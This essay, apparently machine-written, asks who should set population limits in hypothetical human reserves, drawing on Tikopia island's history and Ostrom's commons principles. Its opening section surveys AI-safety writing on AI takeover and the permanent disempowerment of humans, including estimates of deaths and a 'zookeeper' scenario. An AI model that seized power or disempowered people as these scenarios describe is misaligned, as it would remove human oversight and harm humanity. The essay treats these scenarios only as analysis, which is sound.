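# Self-governed population limits in closed communities as a model for human reserves

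## Human reserves and the question of who sets their numbers

A human reserve is a territory, or a fixed share of resources, that remains for humans in a world where AI systems hold most of the power. It could be a planet, a walled-off part of one, a habitat in space, or a permanent income of energy that residents spend as they choose. The residents live on a fixed endowment of land, energy or income, but their number can grow, so somebody eventually has to decide how many people the reserve will hold. That could be the residents themselves or the AI systems that hold power over them.

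No human reserve exists. The idea comes from essays, forum arguments and a few papers about what happens to people if AI systems outgrow human control.

### The idea in writing about AI

Many of these writers begin with the resources that preserving humans would take. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on extinction from AI, If Anyone Builds It, has a page on this titled *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* It calculates that 8 billion people, at about 100 watts per body, need some 800 gigawatts, while Earth intercepts only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, which would lose them well under a billionth of the resources they could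 eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads (software emulations of their brains) might take a trillionth.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the fullest case that humans are heading for a reserve. Farm animals suffer because farmers extract something from them, but a mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour, and so no reason to make people's lives worse as a side effect of using them. Once its lead was overwhelming, people would pose no danger to it either. Slight goodwill would then be enough to keep humanity alive, just as humans would presumably save a civilisation of intelligent octopuses if doing so were trivial and safe. The essay predicts a good quality of life within the human share, but people could not expect a bigger share, because even a superintelligence has limited matter and energy.

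A commenter on the essay called this a very fragile equilibrium. If the AIs valued people a little less, people would go extinct, and if they valued people a little more, AIs and people would really share power. This worry seems fair, and the author concedes that the argument fails without some minimal goodwill.

Human reserves are also described, less flatteringly, as zoos. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists a "zookeeper" outcome among possible futures, in which the AI keeps some people alive and looks after them to an extent. The paper also draws a comparison with conservation, arguing that if even selfish humanity can set aside vast tracts of land for other species, a superintelligence is unlikely to see people as rivals for its resources. Conservation is an uncomfortable model because park wardens also decide how many elephants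 a park should hold. On December 4, 2026, the researcher Vie McCoy announced a resignation from OpenAI over fears of this kind. The Intellectualist (2026), in *OpenAI Researcher Resigns, Warns Humanity Could Be Ruled by Machines*, quoted McCoy's summary, "p(zoo) rather than p(doom)", where p(doom) is shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe.

Many people doubt that any reserve would come about. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky responds to the argument that an AI would spare Earth because doing so would take so little of its resources. If an AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, leaving a gap so that daylight still reached Earth would use up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sunlight it could collect. That is the ratio of $77 to Bernard Arnault's fortune of $170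 billion, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Yudkowsky grants that rich people pay for odd things. He argues only that they pay for things they want, so the size of the Solar System guarantees nothing to people the AI does not care about. Soares adds, in *But why would the AI kill us*, that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of aligning it.

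The two camps roughly agree on the resources needed to keep people alive but disagree about whether AIs would have a motive to do it. Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that a small motive would exist and be enough at around 70%. Greenblatt still guesses that a hostile takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation and carry a 25% risk of extinction. One commenter put the chance of the AI caring at all at no more than 10 to 15%. These are guesses, and Greenblatt describes the notes as low-effort. The motive would also affect how many people an AI kept. An AI that kept humans as a scientific curiosity, or as a hedge against needing them later, could settle for a few thousand, while one that cared about the people already alive would have to start with billions.

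Humans could also keep control and choose the reserve for themselves. *Sanctuary for Humans* proposes walling off the Earth or the Solar System and reserving it forever for humans only, so that people can think about the rest of the universe without fearing for their own lives. One star system out of perhaps a septillion looks like a small sacrifice. The proposal promises sanctuary indefinitely to everyone now alive, but leaves open how many children and grandchildren may join them.

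### Growth and decline on a fixed endowment

Suppose a reserve starts with 10 million people and an endowment of 100 gigawatts. Each person has 10 kilowatts, a hundred times what the body burns, which leaves plenty for heating, transport and industry. If the population grows by 1% a year, about half the rate of world population growth in the 1960s, it is 10 million × 1.01^*t* after *t* years. It doubles roughly every 70 years, and after 500 years it is about 145 times its original size.

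| Year | Population | Power per head |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million | 10 kW |
| 70 | 20 million | 5 kW |
| 200 | 73 million | 1.4 kW |
| 300 | 198 million | 510 W |
| 400 | 535 million | 190 W |
| 500 | 1.45 billion | 69 W |

In about year 463, each person's share of power drops below the 100 watts a human body uses. People would go hungry well before that, because growing food wastes most of the energy that goes into it.

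A population that keeps growing at any positive rate will eventually outgrow a fixed endowment, and a larger endowment helps surprisingly little. Doubling it adds 70 years, and multiplying it by a thousand adds about 700. Slower growth helps more, but at 0.1% a year the population still reaches the same multiple in about 5,000 years, and some of the writers above consider much longer periods.

A population of digital people could grow much faster than a human one, because copying a mind takes far less time than raising a child. In *niknoble's Shortform*, niknoble worried that digital people would be easy to create and would have as good a claim to resources as anyone else. One answer in the discussion was that whoever creates a new person should provide for that person, so that only the creator's share shrinks. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* replies to a scenario in which people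 hold tradable claims on distant galaxies, and proposes that society hand out most of space in later rounds. A commenter objected that people could exploit this by cloning themselves or reproducing very fast, and the author suggested counting a person's clones as one entity. Dividing resources per person rewards those who add people, even in a community as small as a village.

If the 10 million instead shrink by 1% a year, as happens when every two adults have about one and a half children between them, about 66,000 remain after 500 years, with 1.5 megawatts each, and fewer than a thousand after a little over 900. Such a decline is closer to present conditions than the growth case is. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, whom Pethokoukis quotes in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, think that humanity is probably already having too few children to keep its numbers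 constant, which as far as they can tell has never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. *Depopulation and longtermism*, which draws on the book *After the Spike*, gives reasons from demography, history and economic theory for expecting no automatic force to bring the world back to two children per two adults.

A reserve with a declining population needs a minimum population rather than a cap, but it may need a cap at another time. Average fertility can be low even when a minority has large families. If the children of those families also have large families, the minority's share rises until the total population grows again. Nobody can say how strongly this habit would persist over centuries, so it would be rash to plan only for decline.

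### Checks, carrying capacity and exit

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman and economist Thomas Malthus divided the forces that limit a population into two groups. Preventive checks, such as late marriage, lower births. Positive checks, such as famine, disease and war, raise deaths. A community on fixed land that goes long enough without preventive checks will face positive ones.

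Carrying capacity is the largest number of people that a territory can feed indefinitely with given methods, so a new crop or a better fertiliser changes it. In the reserve above, it depends on how efficiently people turn energy into food. People starve when the population exceeds this capacity, but they would choose to stop growing at a much smaller number.

Exit is a member's practical ability to leave the community and live elsewhere. Someone can escape a strict village's rules by leaving, but an islander without a boat can't, and the residents of a human reserve might have nowhere to go at all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats the lack of an exit option, along with the inability to impose credible sanctions, as one of the conditions that leave humans badly off when they face a stronger AI. The paper does find that even trapped humans have some protection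 if the AI is patient and lives off what they produce, because it then has an interest in leaving them enough to go on producing. This would do little for a reserve whose residents make nothing that the AI wants.

### Three decisions and three views

The question "who controls the population?" combines three decisions that different parties could make: how large the endowment is, how many people live on it, and how to keep the population at that number.

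The endowment does not determine the population limit. A supply of 100 gigawatts supports 10 million people at 10 kilowatts each, or 50 million living more modestly at 2 kilowatts each. Choosing between the two means deciding how people should live and what to give up for the sake of more lives. The limit also does not determine how it is enforced. A cap of 10 million could be maintained through free contraception and a tax on large families, or through forced sterilisation. An AI power might set the limit and leave enforcement to the community, so that residents would do the unpleasant work of upholding a limit they never chose.

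Whether a party should be making one of these decisions is a question of legitimacy, a word with two senses that writers easily confuse. In the normative sense, a rule-maker is legitimate if it has the right to make binding rules. In the sociological sense, which goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, it is legitimate if people believe it has that right. A well-fed population might accept an AI's birth quota without complaint even though nobody had any right to impose it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the essayist Ruxandra Teslo raised the normative question about "handover", the broader idea that humanity cedes its future to a benevolent AI and lives on in comfort. Teslo could not see where the consent of most of humanity comes into such a regime.

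There are three competing views on who should set a reserve's population size. The first is that the community should, because a limit that people make and enforce themselves, through custom, law or vow, is more legitimate and lasts longer. The second is that an outside power should, because voluntary restraint defeats itself, as the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued, and only a power beyond the community's control can maintain a limit. The third is that an outside power should fix the reserve's endowment once and stay out of family life, while the community chooses its own numbers within that endowment and lives with the result.

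Durability, or how long a limit keeps the population within the endowment, is the hardest thing here to judge by reasoning alone. A limit can look sound for two generations and then fail in a famine or after a change of religion.

### What closed communities can offer

History offers some evidence on durability. A closed community is a group whose land cannot expand and whose members cannot easily leave or be replaced from outside. Remote islands and atolls come close to this definition, and monasteries, communes and mountain villages meet parts of it. Like a reserve, but on a smaller scale, these communities had fixed resources, and someone had to limit their numbers. Some set their own limits and others had limits imposed on them, over periods far longer than any experiment could cover.

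One obvious difference between these communities and a future reserve is scale. Tikopia, the Pacific island that is the best-known case, had fewer than two thousand people when anthropologists studied it in the first half of the twentieth century. On an island of that size, everybody knows whose family is growing and whose garden is failing, and much of the enforcement happens through gossip. A reserve of ten million strangers would need a census, courts and an office with power over births, and a rule that works through shame among neighbours may not work at that scale.

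The other difference is modern contraception. Older communities had to limit births through celibacy, late marriage, abstinence and unreliable or dangerous methods, and where those failed some turned to killing infants. Reliable contraception makes it far easier to limit births, without delaying or giving up marriage or sex, so a future reserve could keep to a population cap without most of that suffering. It also makes it easy for people to have fewer children than the community needs, a problem few islanders on crowded land had to think about.

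## How Tikopia limited its numbers, and why it stopped

Tikopia is a volcanic island of about 4.6 square kilometres at the south-eastern edge of Solomon Islands, in the south-west Pacific. A coral reef fringes it, its peak rises to about 350 metres, and more than twenty villages stand on the sandy strip below the hills. The nearest larger island, Vanikoro, is 225 kilometres away. People have lived on Tikopia for about 3,000 years, and most modern counts put the population between 1,000 and 1,400. The island is roughly as densely populated as Germany, and the islanders mostly grow and catch their own food.

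Almost everything in print about how the Tikopia limited their numbers comes from Raymond Firth, a New Zealand anthropologist who lived on the island in 1928–29 and returned in 1952 and 1966. Firth's encyclopedia entry *Tikopia* describes four clans, each under a hereditary chief. Each clan contains about six lineages, families that trace descent through men. Every orchard and garden plot belongs to a lineage, though the clan's chief holds nominal title to it. Nobody sells land, and no outsider holds any. By old custom, anyone may plant an idle garden for a season and give the owners part of the crop.

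Under these rules a family with too many sons ran short of land before the island did. If one man divided his orchards between two sons and his neighbour divided the same area among six, each of the six got a third as much land as each of the two. Islanders told Firth that brothers once would not fish from the same canoe, because one might be tempted to kill the other for land.

### Gardens, pigs and the missing headcount

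Tikopia's food comes from a planted forest. Coconut palms, breadfruit and other fruit and nut trees form the upper storey, and taro, yams and other shade-tolerant crops grow underneath. Firth called this orchard gardening. Nearly all the usable ground is either planted or fallow.

Tikopia's first settlers burned forest to clear land for farming. Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen, who excavated the island in 1977–78, found charcoal from these fires, along with bones of birds and turtles that are missing from later layers. *Stable Isotopic Evidence for Nutrient Rejuvenation and Long-Term Resilience on Tikopia Island* (Swift et al., 2021) reanalyses the animal remains from that dig. As wild food ran down, people kept more pigs. Over many centuries, tree gardens gradually replaced burning. Then, some time late in the period from 1200 to 1800, the pigs disappeared. According to oral tradition, as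 retold in *Tikopia társadalma, amely elkerülte a közlegelők tragédiáját* (Takács-Sánta and Bódi, 2016), the islanders decided around 1600 to kill every pig because pigs ate food that people could have eaten, dug up the gardens and were becoming a privilege of the chiefs.

Pigs turn only a small part of what they eat into meat, so killing the herd raised the island's carrying capacity, as did the tree gardens. Neither change limited the number of people, though admirers of Tikopia tend to confuse raising carrying capacity with limiting population.

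Swift and colleagues studied rat and pig bones to learn whether Tikopia's soil had stayed fertile. Nitrogen has a heavier and a lighter form, and their proportion in the soil passes through plants into animals, so the bones of rats and pigs that lived off human scraps and gardens preserve a trace of the surrounding farmland. In 119 specimens, the share of the heavier form fell from the earliest period to the middle one, as it did on other Polynesian islands after people arrived, and rose again after about 1200. The researchers interpret the rise as a recovery of nutrients when farming changed, but warn that the measure does not directly show how much nitrogen the soil held. They call a system sustainable if its soils never run down and resilient if its soils run down and recover. By those definitions Tikopia was resilient, and its reputation for 3,000 years of sustainability is slightly overstated.

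The island's land area also changed. Kirch and Yen estimated that in the earliest period Tikopia had only about 72% of its present area, or some 3.3 square kilometres, with much wider reef flats around it. The shoreline moved outwards in the last period before European contact. Over the centuries the islanders gained nearly 40% more land and lost a good deal of reef.

None of this evidence includes a population count. Bones and soils can show pressure on food, but not whether younger brothers stayed unmarried. Dates for the start of population control are therefore varying guesses. Takács-Sánta and Bódi put it at around the year 1000. Götmark, in *Do three Pacific islands provide lessons for achieving a sustainable human population*, a post on the blog of the campaign group The Overpopulation Project, thinks it probably began in the middle period but also lists it among the changes of around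 1600. Both say the population then stayed at about 1,200 for centuries. That figure looks suspiciously close to Firth's first count in 1929 and may be little more than that count projected backwards.

If fifty settlers landed on Tikopia in 800 BC, their descendants must have increased by about 0.12% a year on average to reach the island's 1929 population. At 1.4% a year, the island's growth rate in the decades after 1929, they would have reached it in about 240 years. Something held the population down for most of Tikopia's history, but that could have been famine and disease as well as restraint, and anthropologists dispute whether Pacific islanders deliberately regulated their numbers at all.

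### Who could have children

The evidence for the restraints themselves is much better, because Firth arrived while people still practised or remembered them. Takács-Sánta and Bódi collected what he and his successors reported and counted six restraints.

Celibacy probably affected more people than any other limit. The head of a family could order its young men not to marry, and the family's land then went to the children of their older brothers. Poorer families with small holdings did this most. Some women also stayed single because they did not want to become one of several wives. Celibacy ruled out having children but not sex. *The Tikopia and "What Raymond Said"*, by the anthropologist Judith Macdonald, who did fieldwork among the islanders in 1979–80, explains that unmarried people had informal affairs but that Tikopians thought only married couples should have children. A young man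 who defied the order would still have depended on his family's land, which must have been the main reason to obey. Firth could see the result, since an ordinary household often included an unmarried brother or sister, but he would have had to rely on what people said about how fathers told their sons not to marry.

Married couples used withdrawal. They decided this privately and nobody could check, so Firth can only have known what people told him about it. A widely accepted norm also limited families to four children, and Takács-Sánta and Bódi write that families rarely exceeded it.

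Without celibacy, Tikopia's population would have grown even with a limit of four children per family. If a hundred adults, half of them women, all married and every couple had four children who survived, the next generation would number two hundred. If half the adults never married, the 25 couples would have a hundred children, and the population would stay level. If one child in four died young, only a third of adults would have to stay single.

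Abortion ended some pregnancies outside marriage. Takács-Sánta and Bódi found no sign of it within marriage, and they do not say who decided to end a pregnancy. When a married couple had more children than the family could support, the father had the right to decide whether a newborn would live. The sources describe this as an accepted custom and mention no penalty for a father who kept a fifth child.

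Much of the testimony on these two practices probably came from men. Macdonald went to Tikopia suspecting that Firth, as a man, had been shut out of women's groups and so had underrated them. Later evidence came from James Spillius, an anthropologist who accompanied Firth in 1952. His handwritten *Charts of Births, Abortions, Infanticide, Pregnancies* (1953) lists such events from March 1952 to March 1953, with the mother's name, the child's sex, and dates of birth and death. Spillius made these records on the spot, so they are stronger evidence than recollections of what people used to do. They also suggest that both practices outlasted 45 years of resident mission teaching.

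The list of six also includes suicide, which lowered the population but is hard to see as a limit that anybody set.

The last restraint is exile, though the evidence for it includes voluntary departures as well as banishment. A chief could send a person away to sea, for theft among other things. Others left before a chief could banish them, to escape shame, or because they preferred the risk of a voyage to hunger after a cyclone. Islanders called such a departure *forau*. Takács-Sánta and Bódi regard exile as a death sentence in practice, since no habitable island was near. But some exiles could have survived, because Firth writes that Tikopians kept up irregular contact with other islands throughout their history, by hard and often dangerous canoe voyages. Chiefs used exile mainly to punish people, and the drop in population was a by-product.

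The evidence for expulsions of whole groups is even less clear. Firth knew of them "according to tradition", which holds that struggles over land and power ended with the slaughter or expulsion of sections of the population. Takács-Sánta and Bódi, who also rely on Firth, call war on Tikopia exceptional. Both accounts can be true if such wars were rare and drastic. But a single war that drove out a large part of the population could have reduced it more than decades of family planning, and Malthus would have called it a positive check. If the traditions are accurate, violence was part of how the island kept its population within the limits of its land for so long.

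### Chiefs, neighbours and beliefs

Every year the chiefs gave ritual speeches that held up a population without growth as the ideal. These speeches are the most important evidence for the view that Tikopia had an internal limit. In them, people with authority publicly discussed the size of the whole population, which a father worried about his own garden had no need to do. But the speeches were only exhortation, and the chiefs controlled just one of the six restraints, exile. Household heads decided who could marry, couples decided about contraception, and fathers decided about newborns.

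Takács-Sánta and Bódi explain the island's success with Hardin's *tragedy of the commons*, a model in which herders ruin an open pasture because each of them gains by adding another cow. They suggest that Tikopia has no herders, only cows that can decide for themselves how many calves will share the grass. In the 2021 English version of their article, *Hardin's Mistake*, they argue that Tikopia is a counterexample to Hardin's 1968 claim that no flourishing population in the world had kept its growth at zero for any length of time.

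They list four ways to change how people use a commons: government laws and incentives, pressure within a small community, the spread of information, and a change in values. They think Tikopia probably used all four at once, while modern societies rely mostly on laws and information, and their voters may remove leaders who ask them to consume less.

Of the four, community pressure has the clearest support. Everybody knew everybody, and the worst a thief faced was often ridicule. People composed songs about thefts. Firth (1990) notes in *Sex and Slander in Tikopia Song* that most Tikopian singing was choral, so a mocking song would have come from a crowd.

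Takács-Sánta and Bódi describe government by chiefs, who controlled fishing, fresh water, planting and harvest. The chiefs had no soldiers. They held power because people thought the chiefs' well-being and the land's were connected, and because a chief who broke that link would presumably have lost their trust. The *maru*, close male relatives of a chief, carried out his orders and also spoke for commoners. If people thought a ruling too harsh, a maru could bring the chief a gift and ask him to reconsider, which let the chief back down without losing face. The system is attractive, but nearly all of the examples concern food and water, with little about births.

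The argument is weakest on information. Nobody wrote anything down on Tikopia, so there is no record of how knowledge about gardens or contraception spread, and Takács-Sánta and Bódi admit that this part is entirely speculative. There is better evidence for values, in the chiefs' speeches and the four-child norm, but Firth heard about that norm in 1929, and it may not be as old as the tree gardens.

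Tikopia fits Hardin's model only in part. Hardin's pasture is open to everybody, whereas Tikopia's land belonged to lineages. A couple with many children mainly crowded their own heirs, so they had a private reason for restraint that Hardin's herders lack. The reef was closer to a true commons, as were other people's gardens in a famine, when hungry people started to steal from them. Because lineages held so much of the land, it is difficult to tell how much restraint the community had to impose.

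### The mission teacher and the marriages

The Melanesian Mission, an Anglican body, first made contact with Tikopia in 1858, but the islanders did not allow a mission teacher to live there until 1907. He came from the Banks Islands, married a Tikopian woman and stayed for the rest of his life. By about 1923 half of the population was Christian. When Firth arrived in 1928, according to the encyclopedia article *Tikopia Religion*, three of the four chiefs and half of the people still practised the old religion. The system Firth saw was therefore already breaking down.

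The mission disliked the old dances and long hair on young men, and suspended converts who went back to them. Its rule on sex had much larger consequences. The mission largely succeeded in banning affairs among unmarried people and pressed those who had them to marry. Younger brothers, who had been able to have lovers without marrying, now had to give up affairs or marry, and many evidently married. Macdonald attributes the later population explosion to this change. Removing the limit on marriage was enough to produce growth under the four-child norm, as the arithmetic above shows.

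Published figures for Tikopia's population growth differ slightly. Firth's encyclopedia entry gives about 1,270 people in 1929 and about 1,750 in 1952. The Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia Island* gives Firth's 1929 count as 1,278 and a rounded 1,700 for the 1950s. Götmark gives 1,800 for 1950, and Takács-Sánta and Bódi describe a rise from about 1,200 to about 1,700. Most of these differences come from rounding. But 1,200 is the supposed steady population of earlier centuries, and using it as the 1929 starting point makes the growth look faster than it was.

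If Tikopia had 1,278 people in 1929 and 1,750 in 1952, its population grew by a factor of 1.37 in 23 years. That is about 1.4% a year, a rate that would double the population in about 51 years. If the 1929 population was 1,200, the rate was nearly 1.7%. The island had about 3,600 square metres per person in 1929 and about 2,600 in 1952, including cliffs and lake.

Two population counts cannot show how much of the growth came from extra marriages. The British claimed Tikopia towards the end of the nineteenth century and rarely exercised control until after the Second World War, but Firth thought that outside government and Christianity had together made slaughter and expulsion very unlikely by the later twentieth century. If people had also stopped setting out on desperate voyages, the population would have grown further. The mission's role in the growth is still the best supported, because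 the timing fits and the mechanism is clear. *We the Tikopia* (Firth, 1936) already had a chapter on the subject, titled "A Modern Population Problem".

### Famine and departure

Cyclones hit the island in 1952 and 1953, and Firth and Spillius were there for part of the famine that followed. According to Takács-Sánta and Bódi, who draw on Spillius's account, theft of food became so common that it dominated the public assemblies, or *fono*. The island normally held one a year but held several during the famine. Chiefs stayed away, and commoners and maru decided what to do, influenced by respected older men. Firth describes modern assemblies less flatteringly, as occasions when the maru call people together to hear the chiefs' instructions. The chiefs did not go hungry, even when others did.

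The islanders blamed the famine partly on the storms and partly on there being too many people now that the old restraints had gone. As a long-term remedy they favoured emigration, which had by then become possible. After two generations of the mission, they still knew what had kept the population down, but they apparently made no serious attempt to bring the restraints back.

Tikopians who left the island for work or school often died, and Firth in effect warned against leaving in his 1936 book. Around 1900, recruiters took twenty men to a plantation on Guadalcanal, and only one survived, even though the manager had excused them from work when they grew homesick. Other groups of recruits fared about as badly, and children whom the mission took away to school pined and died. The colonial government then exempted Tikopia from labour recruiting. In 1949 Unilever tried again, on a plantation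 in the central Solomons. Many of the Tikopians died of malaria, and Macdonald adds that some died of unhappiness. The rest disliked fixed hours and feared the magic of their fellow workers from Malaita. Unilever decided not to recruit any more Tikopians.

The chiefs asked Spillius to change the company's mind. He explained to its managers how Tikopians worked and organised themselves, and Unilever agreed to another trial with land for their own crops, a site for a church, flexible hours and no obligation to work beside the Malaitans. They soon outproduced the Malaitans, who had been the best workers until then. No other group of workers had such terms. A later ethnographer, Eric Larson, pointed out how well this suited the company, which could play one group off against another.

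Tikopians began settling permanently on other islands in 1956. Under the government's scheme, according to the Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia and Santa Ana Resettlement Scheme*, settlers received plots of eight to ten acres and could obtain a perpetual title for a small sum after cultivating them for three years. On Tikopia in 1952, 12 to 15 people had shared that much land. By 1965, 500 Tikopians lived at Nukufero in the Russell Islands, and others settled on San Cristobal and Vanikoro. They kept their language and customs, and the chiefs appointed men to lead them.

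Firth's early evidence was sound but incomplete. Tikopians who left alone or in small gangs, on terms set by others, tended to die, but those who moved as a community, with land and some say over how they lived, did well. By about 1980, roughly 1,100 people lived on the island and another 1,200 in the settlements and around Honiara, the national capital. The island's population had fallen by more than a third since 1952, but the total number of Tikopians had continued to grow, by about 1% a year.

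Emigration therefore replaced the internal limit. This worked because Tikopia belonged to a colony with spare land and a company short of labour. A human reserve may have no such neighbours, and if it dropped its own restraints, it would face smaller shares for everyone or a famine that no one could leave.

### What people remembered in 1980

The last chiefs who held to the old religion accepted baptism in the mid-1950s, after deciding that too many commoners had become Christian and that the island should share one faith. When Macdonald did her fieldwork in 1980, islanders described the conversion as a choice among all the religions available in the Solomons. They said the chiefs had turned down Catholicism because unmarried priests were unnatural, and Seventh-day Adventism because its ban on shellfish would have spoiled their diet. People said half-jokingly that the chiefs picked the Anglicans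 for making the fewest demands. The objection to unmarried priests is odd because Tikopia had told its own younger sons to stay single, though it had never required them to give up sex.

The islanders told a similar story about taxes. Firth had watched a dispute over whether Tikopians working elsewhere should pay the government's poll tax, and he later heard that they had paid. By 1980 the story was about the island itself. In it, the government threatens to withdraw its medicine, teachers and boat, a chief covers his head with a cloth, and three waves rise from a calm sea and smash the boat. Macdonald read such stories as a people defining themselves as they wished to be. They are evidence of what Tikopians believed about their right to govern themselves, which is legitimacy in the sociological sense, but they are poor evidence of who decided what in 1910 or 1929.

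Firth's books also make later testimony harder to interpret. Few islanders could read them, but many knew what was in them and regarded them as the verdict of the chiefs. A nurse spent an hour telling Macdonald about traditional childbirth and ended with "at least, that's what Raymond said." Macdonald's thesis supervisor kept marking passages as unacknowledged quotations from Firth, and she replied that the islanders had said the same things to her. She thought the agreement might simply reflect a culture that had changed little in fifty years. Even so, islanders who confirm Firth's account of the old restraints are not independent witnesses to them.

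Macdonald found that in 1980 the women of Tikopia had even less social and ritual importance than Firth had suggested, though she had expected to find that he had underrated them. Religion, politics and public affairs belonged to men. A man assigned to her as a son-in-law told her to stop wandering around the island and stay in the house unless the family gardens needed her. According to Firth's entry, men had held all positions of political and ritual power. If the rules Macdonald found also held in 1929 and 1952, women had little part in public decisions about a limit that governed their own pregnancies. This raises the separate question of whether such a limit can be legitimate.

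Emigration had also changed who stayed single. Under the old system, a father chose certain sons to remain unmarried. Now young men left for paid work and often married women from other islands, so only one girl in three on Tikopia could expect to marry. Nobody had chosen the others to stay single. Marriage was the only status open to a woman, and the women who stayed behind gained no standing by taking over men's jobs, such as climbing coconut trees and sometimes paddling canoes. The lack of husbands still limited the population effectively, because if only a third of women have children, each mother needs about six to keep the population level.

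### The island since Cyclone Zoe

If the growth of 1929–52 had continued, about 3,500 people would have been living on Tikopia when Cyclone Zoe struck in December 2002. There were probably fewer than 1,400. Ole Mertz, a Danish geographer, and colleagues studied farming and diet on the island in the years after the storm. In 2010 they reported a count of about a thousand chickens and 13 pigs. Pigs had returned after an absence of some four centuries. Soil productivity was still good, and Mertz thought that the intensive farming need not cause lasting decline, "provided there is no substantial increase in the resident (de facto) population" (quoted by Götmark). The leaders Firth described had shared this concern about population growth, fearing food shortages at 300 people per square kilometre.

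Swift and colleagues note that outside food arrives too rarely for Tikopians to rely on it in ordinary years, but that relief has been necessary after severe cyclones. A crowded modern population could therefore survive a storm that would have starved their great-grandparents. This makes it harder to draw a lesson about durability from Tikopia, since the island no longer has to live on its own harvest in the worst year.

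The latest census figures are on City Population's *Tikopia* page, which takes them from the national statistics office.

| Year | People on the island | People per square km |
|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 1,278 | 278 |
| 1952 | about 1,750 | 380 |
| about 1980 | about 1,100 | 239 |
| 1999 | 1,346 | 293 |
| 2009 | 1,285 | 279 |
| 2019 | 1,060 | 230 |

Between 2009 and 2019 the island lost about 17% of its people, while the population of Solomon Islands rose by 40%. Young Tikopians are evidently still leaving. The island had 260 people aged 10 to 19 but only 106 in their twenties, and women outnumbered men by 572 to 488. A shortage of children does not explain the decline, since 390 of the 1,060 residents were under 15. The Joshua Project's *Tikopia in Solomon Islands*, a missionary database page and a weak source for demography, lists 6,800 Tikopians in the whole country. If that is even roughly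 right, there are about five times as many Tikopians as in 1929, and more than four in five live elsewhere.

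## The case for limits a community sets for itself

Tikopian families limited their numbers through customs that their relatives upheld, until a mission disrupted those customs. People who want a human reserve to set its own population limit think this pattern is general. They argue that residents who make a limit know why they need it, notice when a neighbour ignores it, accept what they lose by it and can change it when conditions change. An AI power that set the limit could not count on any of this. It might also weaken the restraint residents already had, because people who would have fewer children for their neighbours' sake may not feel obliged to do so for a quota.

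The argument is partly moral. A limit on births affects people's marriages and bodies, so if anyone has the right to impose one, the people who will live under it have the best claim. It is harder to say whether a majority may bind a couple who voted no. Supporters also predict that self-imposed limits last longer than limits imposed by outsiders. They have real evidence for this, though almost none of it concerns births.

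### Eight principles from lasting commons

The main source is *Governing the Commons* (1990) by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. The book examines shared resources, such as fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation water, where each person's use leaves less for the others. Ostrom answered Hardin's tragedy of the commons with cases, including the Swiss village of Törbel, in which users wrote their own rules and sustained the resource, sometimes for centuries.

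The rules differed from place to place, so Ostrom looked for features that the lasting systems shared. She found eight and called them design principles. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, a page from the research centre that carries on her work, failed systems usually lack them. The Workshop calls a system robust if it makes the resource more likely to last and if people keep following the rules across generations, which is close to what durability means for a population limit. Ostrom wrote the principles for shared resources, but each has an equivalent for births.

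1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows which resource the rules cover and who may use it. A reserve would have to fix its endowment and decide who counts as a member, including people who marry in and, if it admits them, copied minds.
2. Rules that fit local conditions, with benefits in proportion to costs. A farmer who takes more water does more of the digging. People who go without children would need something in return, perhaps a larger income or a first claim on care in old age. Tikopia did badly here, since the younger brother stayed single and his older brother's children got the land.
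3. Collective choice. Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them. For births this has to include women, whom Tikopia largely kept out of public decisions.
4. Monitoring. The people who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them. In a reserve, residents would run the census and publish the food and energy available per head.
5. Graduated sanctions. A first offence brings a small penalty and repeated offences bring larger ones. One child over the limit might mean a slightly higher tax.
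6. Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes. Couples would want a hearing about twins, second marriages and children who had died.
7. Outside authorities respect the community's right to make rules. An AI power would have to leave the reserve's decisions alone, and nobody in the reserve could make it do so.
8. Nested tiers. Large systems build up rule-making in layers from the smallest group. Ten million people could form 5,000 communities of 2,000, each with an allowance within a total that they negotiate together.

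Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly tested the principles, and found good support for them. As the Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management* explains, the review also split the principles on boundaries, local fit and monitoring into two parts each. For instance, it separated monitoring the land from monitoring the people on it. A reserve could monitor its land strictly and its people hardly at all, publishing how much land and energy each newborn would inherit and leaving couples to decide how many children to have.

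These studies concern resources such as forests and fisheries. They show which features go together with survival, but not that those features cause it. A village whose people get along may both write good rules and look after its forest, in which case the rules deserve less credit than they seem to.

### Where births differ from water and fish

Graduated sanctions depend on repeated small offences, so they are a poor fit for birth limits. A farmer who takes too much water one week can take less the next, but a couple cannot undo a birth, and most couples would break a limit only once or twice in their lives. A fine large enough to deter them would also leave less money for the child's food. Punishing a household for having a child would be hard to justify to that child, and *Learning from regulatory failure*, a 2024 study of how groups design enforcement, warns that badly justified punishment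 erodes both the legitimacy of rules and people's own motives for keeping them.

The damage from extra births also comes late. Herders can see when a pasture is overgrazed, but an extra child eats little for years and needs a full share of land or energy only as an adult. By then the parents have enjoyed having a large family and are growing old.

Births change who belongs to the group. Ostrom's first principle assumes that a community can define who may use the commons. Many village commons coped with growth by tying rights to a fixed number of households, and the sons and daughters who did not inherit those rights found work elsewhere. In a reserve without exit they would stay, with as good a claim to a share as anyone.

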